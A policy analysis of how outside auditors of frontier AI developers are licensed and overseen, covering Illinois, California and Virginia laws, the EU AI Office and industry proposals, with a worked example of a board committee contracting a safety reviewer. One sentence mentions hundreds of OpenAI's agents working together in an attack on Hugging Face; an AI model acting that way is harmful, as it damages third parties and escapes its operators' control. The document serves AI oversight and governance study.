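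Auditors must work to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American finance, "generally accepted auditing standards" are rules on planning an audit, gathering evidence and staying sceptical. They don't specify how safe a model should be. The criteria for that come from the act and the company. The act lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but each company chooses its own thresholds.

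Suppose a company's rule requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on a virology test, and the company releases a model that scored 52%. The auditor would report compliance, and would do the same if the threshold were 95%. If the company released a model that scored 65% without the extra safeguards, the auditor would have to describe the deviation and the company's reasons for it. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, with trade secrets and details that could endanger security removed. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency would get the redacted copy.

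The attorney general could then sue for a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. For the smallest company the audit rules cover, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The act doesn't provide for taking the model off the market.

A safety committee might find another part of the report more useful, where the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. From 2027, directors will also receive, at least once a quarter, the safety concerns that staff have raised through an anonymous channel, except those that accuse the directors themselves.

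Illinois does not license the auditors. They must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, but the developer chooses and pays them. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest. The Illinois act does not expressly stop a firm from examining controls it helped design, a practice the Sarbanes-Oxley Act largely prevents in financial auditing.

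Nobody inspects the audits either, and the act could make inspection hard to add later. Developers must give auditors all the material they reasonably need, but can forbid them from taking notes or keeping copies. PCAOB inspectors review financial audits using the auditor's files, but an AI auditor's files might be nearly empty.

### California: voluntary designation and a compulsory register

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. Both give the work to the state's Government Operations Agency.

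The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) creates a category of "independent verification organisations", AI auditors that the agency has designated as expert in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish the requirements for applicants and develop procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. It can take away a designation for reasons including conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity and misstatements in an audit report. Designated organisations must report on their methods every year.

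The law expressly says that no developer has to use a designated organisation, and that a company is not liable just because it failed to meet a standard under the law. A company sued over harm from its AI can point to an audit done under such a standard, but the court need not treat the audit as conclusive. This gives developers some reason to hire a designated organisation, though probably not a strong one.

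SB 813 also leaves open most of what an examiner would measure. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant qualifies. An earlier version would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety and allowed audits to test a model against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law replaced these provisions with a report to the legislature and working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

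The other law, AB 1405, comes closer to licensing auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can refer the case to the attorney general and, after notice and a chance to fix the problem, remove the auditor from the register.

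Getting onto the register looks easy. An applicant pays a fee and supplies its contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedure. The law doesn't set an exam, though it does require the auditor to assign competent people to each job. The agency would normally discover incompetence only after somebody complained. It may adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence, which could make the register more demanding.

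The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not examine a system or control that it materially helped to design or run.
- Nobody who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months may take part in the audit.
- Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking one for a year afterwards.
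- The auditor must keep the evidence behind its conclusions for at least ten years.

California-licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's rules. The ten-year retention rule has no such exception for them. It is also hard to reconcile with Illinois law, which lets a developer stop its auditor from keeping material.

AB 1405 also requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Few are available for severe risks from frontier models. Where standards are missing, the report must still describe what the auditor did not assess and where the auditor lacked evidence or access. A committee would learn a lot from these disclosures, and auditors can make them before the science is settled.

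Illinois doesn't license the auditors it makes developers hire. California will register auditors, but frontier developers don't have to hire one, because the state's SB 53 requires safety frameworks without requiring an outside audit of them.

### Virginia: a study

Virginia considered full licensing and then chose to study it. The February version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) would have had the state's information technology agency license verification organisations. The version that became law on 8 April only orders a report from a legislative commission on technology and science. It took effect on 1 July, according to FastDemocracy's record of HB 797 (2026).

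The commission must consider whether anyone can measure AI risk well enough, what standards exist and what a verification framework would cost. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), it must consider licensing only if it first recommends a framework. The report was due on 1 November 2026. HB 797 does not cover any developers, set criteria for auditors or contain penalties.

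Fathom (2026), a group that promotes verification organisations, praised Virginia as the first state to advance the idea through legislation. The state budgeted $25,000 for the study (Virginia General Assembly, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). That is about a twelfth of Brundage and colleagues' lowest cost estimate for the most basic audit of a single developer.

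### Whether a certifying regulator now exists

As of December 2026, no American public authority licenses or inspects the people who audit frontier developers' safety. The nearest thing is the accreditation of firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no limit on risk. But American law now requires independent audits of frontier developers starting in 2028, and California will control who may carry out some AI audits starting in 2029.

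Supporters sometimes overstate what these laws do. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says that California has created a state licensing process and that Virginia told its commission to recommend licensing legislation. California's register resembles a licence in that auditors will need permission and can lose it, but it doesn't test their competence. Virginia's commission may recommend nothing. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum more cautiously told MLex (2026) that California's laws are a first step towards future audit requirements.

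Congress could override the state laws before the first Illinois audit begins. Skadden notes that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state law that regulates AI developers.

### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much greater power over developers than any American state. It alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out.

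Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times the Illinois maximum for a first violation.

The Office does not approve models before release or license the outside evaluators whom developers hire under the EU's Code of Practice. The AI Act does provide for approved assessors, called notified bodies, but they check certain high-risk uses of AI, such as some biometric systems, and not general-purpose models.

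The Office can, however, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 covers how it appoints them and how companies must give them access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Because the developer doesn't choose these experts, the arrangement removes part of the conflict of interest that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. But an appointment covers only one evaluation, and a board committee in California can't rely on it as a credential when hiring an auditor.

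The Office also prefers to start with talks. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice and said little would change in August, except that these talks might intensify. They are a sensible way to get information from companies, but talks that end in agreement may leave no public decision for other companies or auditors to follow, so a common standard will take longer to emerge.

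Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. Unlike Illinois, the Office can act against a company that has followed its own framework if the framework is too weak. A developer whose virology threshold was 95% would have to justify it to officials who could order a change.

### Proposals in Washington

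The federal proposals include a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the FRONTIER Act and a bill that Anthropic drafted. Any of them could affect how developers comply with the Illinois law, which lets a developer meet a federal standard instead if that standard requires independent audits substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, those in Illinois. A federal law that overrode state laws would not have to meet this condition.

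Politico made Anthropic's draft public in October 2026. The Next Web reported that under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

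The lack of a licence matters less if someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator. Anthropic has elsewhere proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, which could keep bad evaluators from getting work even without licensing. But whoever ran the system would have much the same difficulty as a licensing board in deciding what makes an evaluator good.

### An industry regulator on the FINRA model

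Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American brokerage firms. By law, almost every firm that trades securities for the public must join FINRA and help pay for it. FINRA writes rules, tests brokers before they can work, inspects firms and punishes those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

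An industry body can pay salaries that a government agency can't, and its experts may change a rule faster than a legislature could. These advantages matter for AI because few people outside the developers understand the newest models. But FINRA supervises brokers, not auditors. A body closely modeled on it would examine the AI developers itself, so it would need a strong public agency to oversee it, as the SEC oversees FINRA.

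FINRA's record is mixed. In 2009, a review its own board commissioned found that several sources had warned FINRA about Allen Stanford's investment business years before the fraud collapsed and cost investors about $7 billion. FINRA's staff had not pursued the warnings properly, partly because they doubted that the products were securities. A body overseeing AI auditors could easily make the same mistake with a danger that didn't fit its rules.

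FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can offend any one of them without much risk. A body for frontier AI might have six or eight members. If six companies shared the costs equally, each would provide a sixth of the budget, and the body would have to take any company's threat to leave seriously unless the law made membership compulsory. Under the White House Accord, the companies have already agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Those meetings could grow into something like Hassabis's proposal, but the accord doesn't provide for inspectors or penalties.

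### An AI Audit Standards Board

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, a 2024 paper by Manheim and colleagues, proposes a different body, citing FASB as a model. This permanent board would develop audit methods and keep revising them. The paper argues that writing more audit standards could do harm, because inconsistent standards would multiply, companies would ignore them, and the technology would soon make them outdated.

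Such a board would address one weakness of today's safety frameworks, the fact that each developer can rewrite its own. Any change the board made to a threshold or test would apply to every company at once, and no company could time it to suit a release. The proposal deals mainly with writing standards, so other bodies would still have to enforce them, as the SEC does for FASB.

The table compares the schemes by who would do each job, with US financial auditing for reference.

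| Scheme | Writes standards | Licenses | Inspects | Acts on a bad result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US financial auditing | FASB for accounts, PCAOB for audits | State boards, for accountants | PCAOB | SEC | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Each developer, on topics the act lists | Nobody | Nobody | Attorney general, with fines | Signed; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | State agency, for auditors only | Agency designates volunteers | Agency gets annual reports | Agency can suspend the auditor | Signed; criteria due by 2028 |
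| California AB 1405 | Industry, where standards exist | Agency keeps a compulsory register | Agency may investigate complaints | Agency can remove the auditor | Signed; register due by 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Under study | Under study, if a framework is recommended | Not covered | Not covered | Report due November 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Experts wrote the Code; developers set risk tiers | Nobody, for general-purpose models | Office evaluates models, not auditors | Office, with orders and fines | Powers in force since August 2026 |
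| Anthropic's proposals | Governments and industry | Nobody | A rating system for evaluators | A court could block a model | Draft bill under revision |
| FINRA, Hassabis's model | FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA, for brokers | FINRA, for brokerage firms | FINRA, subject to SEC review | In force for brokers; proposed for AI |
| AI Audit Standards Board | The board | Outside the main proposal | Outside the main proposal | Outside the main proposal | Proposed in 2024 |

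### The case against licensing auditors early

Licensing auditors requires deciding what to test them on, and experts still dispute what the main safety tests measure. An exam written in early 2026 would probably have tested whether an auditor could examine one model at a time. Auditors who had trained for it would have been poorly prepared to investigate an attack that July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together against Hugging Face.

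An official method can also protect bad work. If the state approves a test, auditors who use it can say they did their job, even when a better test was available. They would have little reason to try anything new. CDT lists a greater diversity of approaches and expertise as a benefit of outside assessment, and a single official test would tend to reduce that diversity.

Credit ratings offer a precedent for the worry about incumbents. In 1975 the SEC began to recognise rating agencies for use in its rules, starting with Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. It looked mainly at whether investors already relied on an agency's ratings, which was hard for a new agency to show. The SEC recognised only four more agencies over the next 25 years, and mergers brought the number back to three. Congress opened up the system in 2006, too late to create much competition before the financial crisis. The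 Illinois requirement of "demonstrated competence" could also keep out new auditors if companies read it to mean a long list of past clients.

Fixed costs also favour large firms. Suppose a licence costs a firm $500,000 a year in staff and paperwork. That works out at $25,000 per client for a firm with 20 clients, but $250,000 per client for a small research group with two, which is almost as much as the lowest estimate for a basic audit. Some of the best reviewers of frontier models are small non-profits, and they might drop out while the big accounting and consulting firms stayed.

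The software industry has made part of this case. The Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed AB 1405, and a 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reports the industry's concern that AI auditing was still developing and would be costly. Software companies would rather not pay for audits, but they are right that the methods are immature.

### The case against waiting

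Supporters of early licensing can reply that waiting also entrenches weak methods. The signatories of the White House Accord are to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and Illinois law will require large developers to have one from January 2028. Illinois tells those auditors to follow "best practices", and California refers to "widely recognized industry standards". In a field this new, both phrases will largely come to mean whatever the first auditors did. If developers can freely choose those auditors, they will strongly influence the standard that the law later applies to them.

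Companies also chose their own examiners in the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The auditors there knew how to measure emissions, but their clients preferred a low number.

Accounting also shows the risk of waiting. Audit firms reviewed one another until Enron collapsed, and Congress acted only after investors had lost billions of dollars. A comparable disaster with an AI model could be much harder to recover from. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investment group that supported both California bills, called them together a "thoughtful and durable framework". The bills at least give an existing state agency powers over auditors before a disaster forces the state to improvise them.

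Opponents can reasonably reply that a light licence may be worse than none, because people will think it means more than it does. AB 1405 requires the agency's website to state that registration is not an endorsement, but it also requires auditors to display their registration numbers in all their advertising. A director who sees the number may assume that California has checked the firm's competence.

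Research on other occupations gives some reason to be sceptical of licensing. A 2015 review by the Obama administration found that licensing raises prices and that most studies showed no improvement in quality. But much of that research covered trades in which customers can judge the work themselves, and a patient can judge a pair of glasses far more easily than a safety committee can judge an audit of a frontier model.

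### What an early licence could safely cover

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because only some of what a licence can cover depends on the science. Rules on whether auditors may examine controls they designed, or negotiate for a job with the client, don't depend on how well anyone can measure a model's virology skills. They are unlikely to become obsolete, and a small non-profit can follow them cheaply. The same is true of a duty to keep evidence and to report what the auditor could not see. AB 1405 mostly contains rules of this kind, so the objection that licensing is premature applies less to it than to Virginia's original bill.

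A test of technical competence is riskier. If a state introduces one, it would do better to judge applicants on a sample of their work than on a fixed list of methods, and to make licences expire after a year or two. SB 813 already requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, but that is weaker than an expiry date.

Inspection deserves more attention than legislators have given it. The evidence that oversight made company accounts more credible comes from the years when the PCAOB began inspecting audit firms, and registration alone reveals little about a firm. Inspectors can also start before audit methods are settled, by checking whether an auditor did the work it described and whether its evidence supports its conclusion. METR made a similar check when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Inspectors could sensibly start with the first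 Illinois audits in 2028, if the state assigned someone the job and required developers to let their auditors keep the evidence.

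## Terms on which a committee could rely on an outside review

Illinois's first audits in 2028 and California's register in 2029 will come too late for a committee that hires a reviewer in December 2026, but the committee can write some of what is missing into its contract with the reviewer.

### What outside assessment needs around it

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives eight conditions for effective third-party assessment. CDT warns that a badly built scheme could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed much. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found published audits from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether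 the law applies to their tools, so the researchers often couldn't tell whether a missing audit broke the law.

Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the CDT post, told Rubio-Licht (2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She mentioned measurement standards, ways to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies, and clearly assigned responsibilities. A committee can't create an industry standard or a legal duty, but it can set the measurements for one review and require management to act on the result.

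### Internal audit

Outside reviewers are temporary, so a committee also needs someone inside the company who can follow up. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose a permanent team that examines the developer's own controls and reports directly to the board. A chief audit executive would draw up an audit plan for the board to approve.

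The team could work at three levels. For a company with the invented virology rule, auditors at the model level would check whether the test accurately measures what the model can do and whether the filter blocks dangerous questions. At the system level, they would check whether the company could detect misuse from its logs and whether a thief could copy the model. At the governance level, they would establish who can stop a release and whether anyone can overrule them.

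Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date fastest and findings about governance to last longest. They also expect findings about models to cost the most, because they require scarce specialists. The paper puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a team that audited models once a year would miss about two in three. But an annual check on who can stop a release might be enough.

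Direct access to the board mattered at WorldCom, an American telecommunications company. In 2002 its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, found that the company had inflated its profits by recording billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. The finance chief asked her to delay the audit, but she went to the chair of the board's audit committee. The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed the fraud.

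Cooper could tell the entries were wrong because accounting rules specify how to record such costs. An internal auditor at an AI developer has no comparable rule to apply, so internal audit can't replace outside criteria.

An internal team can't replace outside reviewers, since its staff usually work for the company they examine. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that external assessments offer independence, varied methods and credibility that internal evaluations often can't. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, also describes outside assessments as a complement to the developers' own. But an internal team is better placed to check, months later, whether management has fixed the problems the outsiders found.

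### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose the company with the virology rule plans to release a new model on 1 June. Its own team has tested an early version on 100 questions, and the model scored 52%, below the 60% threshold. In February the board's safety committee arranges an outside review.

The committee first asks the full board for the power to hold back the release, because management may ignore a bad report if the committee can only advise. It then chooses the reviewer, signs the contract and pays a fixed fee from its own budget. Management can comment on the candidates but can't veto or dismiss one, and nobody who helped design the controls may apply. These terms guard against a reviewer who softens findings to please management, as the auditors in Gujarat did for the factories that paid them.

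The committee and the reviewer settle the criteria by the end of February, before any testing. The reviewer points out that on a test of 100 questions, a model whose true score was 62% would still pass nearly four times in ten. They lengthen the test to 400 questions of the same kind and require the top of the 95% margin of error to stay below 60%, which means the model must score 55% or less. If the questions are independent, a model with a true score of 62% would now pass only about once in 400 attempts, but a model with a true score of 52% would fail about one time in ten.

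They also agree that the reviewer will test the model for three weeks, with the filter off and the best software tools available. Nobody can change any of this later without a recorded committee vote. Otherwise, people who had seen the score could choose a threshold or method to suit it.

The terms also list what the review leaves out: theft of the model, hacking, models that only staff use, and hands-on laboratory skills. Without this list, a director might take a good virology result as approval of the whole company. The committee writes down who covers each item. Internal audit covers theft and the staff-only models, and another evaluator covers hacking. Nobody is testing laboratory skills, and the committee knows this before it votes.

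The contract gives the reviewer the same access to the model, records and offices as the staff who built the model. It also lets the reviewer hold private interviews and contact the committee's chair directly. The company must keep an exact copy of the tested model. According to DoNews' *AI评估机构论坛发布第三方风险评估最低标准* (2026), a machine-written news brief, a forum of AI evaluators asked developers in September for similar access, the freedom to publish and legal protection from retaliation.

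Broad access keeps management from showing the reviewer only the favourable evidence. If management refuses a request, the reviewer tells the chair within two days, and the committee treats the refusal as a failed test unless it accepts management's reason. Otherwise, a company could do better by hiding a bad result than by disclosing it.

The committee receives the complete report. The company may cut details from the public version only if they would help attackers or reveal trade secrets, and the reviewer states whether the cuts affect the conclusion. This prevents the company from making a critical report seem mild by deleting the evidence. The contract also lets the reviewer give its findings to regulators. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a critique of New York's AI safety law, compares findings withheld from regulators under a confidentiality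 agreement to a solved crime that never reaches the prosecutor.

The reviewer must send its first draft to management and the committee on the same day. It must later list the changes management asked for, say which it made, and record any disagreement with management or within its own team. It must also give a range for each important estimate and say how confident it is. These terms guard against vague wording that the reviewer and management can both accept, such as "very low" risk.

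Finally, the committee decides in advance what each result will require. If the model scores 55% or less, it needs only ordinary safeguards. If it scores higher, or the reviewer can't reach a conclusion, the company must add stronger safeguards and the reviewer must test them before release. Any exception requires a vote and published reasons. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Bogen wants to know what happens when evaluators find a problem. By May, management will have promised the model to customers, which will make it much harder for the committee to agree on an answer.

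On 20 May the reviewer reports a score of 57%, higher than the company's team had found, because the reviewer's tools got more out of the model. Management points out that 57% is below 60%, but the top of the margin of error is about 62%, so under the February terms the model needs stronger safeguards. The company adds them, the reviewer tries for three weeks to get past them and fails, and the company releases the model in late June.

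The report covers only the version of the model the reviewer tested. It lapses if the company retrains the model or gives it new tools, so that management can't use an old result to justify releasing a more capable system.

### If the report says that the controls operated as described

Suppose the reviewer had instead examined the company's controls over the same period and reported that they operated as described. If the reviewer had the access the contract specified, the committee may infer that the company ran its tests before release, that the filter was on where it should have been, and that the right people approved the decision. The committee can also trust management's records somewhat more in future.

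It may not infer that the controls were strong enough, since the reviewer compared them only with the company's own description.

The committee can learn more from the review by also asking whether the controls, if they work as described, would keep the risk below a stated limit. Accountants who examine a company's controls often give separate opinions on how the controls are designed and how they operate. For the opinion on design, the committee would have to set the limit, and the reviewer might reasonably say that the evidence doesn't support an answer.

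### If the report says that the residual risk is acceptable

The committee's main question is whether the residual risk is acceptable. A reviewer who calls it acceptable is combining an estimate of the risk with a judgement about how much risk is worth taking, and the reviewer's technical expertise applies mainly to the estimate. The Frontier Model Forum says that whether a model meets the acceptable threshold depends partly on where the developer deploys it and on the broader risk landscape.

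Suppose the committee borrows the British figure for industrial accidents and sets a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the yearly chance that the model helps someone kill 50 or more people. The reviewer estimates that chance at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 1,000, and calls it acceptable because the model will also speed up vaccine research. Part of that range is above the limit, so under the committee's own criteria the report doesn't support release. The directors may still value vaccine research enough to accept the risk, but they would then be changing their limit and should say so.

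If the whole range had been below 1 in 5,000, the committee could infer that an independent expert who had seen the evidence and was free to object thought the risk was within the limit. That would be considerably better evidence than management's word, though still not a measurement of the risk.

A risk estimate can also depend on whether the controls worked. Suppose the filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, and the reviewer assumes that it covers every customer. A separate check of the controls shows that the company switched it off for one large customer who sends 2% of the dangerous requests. About 21 in 1,000 therefore get through, which is 21 times the estimate that a committee with only the risk report would have relied on.

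*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) treats process and outcome as "complementary but incomplete signals" of a system's quality. The researchers tried their method on a tool that labels business documents and another that allocates housing aid, so they have no results for frontier models. But the filter example suggests that a safety committee should want reports on both process and outcome, and should ask whoever estimates the risk to list the controls the estimate relies on.

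### Whether the committee can judge the criteria

Directors can scrutinise the criteria for a review even if they can't judge the technology. Most couldn't tell whether a particular virology question is a good one, but they can ask what result would make the model fail. If nobody can describe one, the test isn't a real constraint. They can also pay a second expert to challenge the criteria before testing begins, and use competitors' frameworks and outside ratings to find anything the company has left out.

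How much risk to accept isn't a purely technical question, so a virologist has no special authority to settle it. A committee whose directors answer to shareholders may not have that authority either, since the people who might die have no vote. Public authorities have a better claim to set the limit, but until they do, a limit the committee has written down is easier to challenge than one that exists only in executives' minds.

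The objection holds for the question of whether the danger begins at 60%. If two competent experts put that point at 45% and 70%, the directors have no good way to tell who is right. They can choose the lower figure, though that costs money and may delay a harmless model. But even the lower figure may be too high, and no contract term would reveal that.

### Whether the company will choose a lenient reviewer

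The committee is part of the company, and its members may hold shares and want the launch to go ahead as much as management does. Taking the choice of reviewer away from management removes one source of pressure but doesn't give the committee a reason to pick the toughest candidate. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor writes that careless firms can undercut firms that do the work properly. The writer would benefit from stricter rules, but careful audits do generally take more time.

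Some reviewers depend less than others on the companies they review. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research writes that the group isn't very dependent on official relationships with developers, and that being shut out would be a "bummer" but wouldn't threaten its existence. A committee could ask candidate reviewers how much of their income or access depends on the company, and which developers they have criticised in public.

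The committee could also draw the reviewer at random from a shortlist. If one of four candidates is lenient, a company that wants leniency can choose that candidate every time, while a random draw would select them one time in four. But a committee that wanted an easy review could fill the shortlist with lenient reviewers.

An outside body would therefore have to keep the list. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding and protect evaluators' independence. It says that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. Government bodies such as UK AISI also test models, so this claim is too strong, but it does describe the reviewers a committee can hire.

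Until such a body exists, a committee could borrow the back-checks from Gujarat and have a second team repeat part of the review on the preserved copy of the model, without seeing the first team's results. The field has so few qualified people, though, that the two teams may well know each other.
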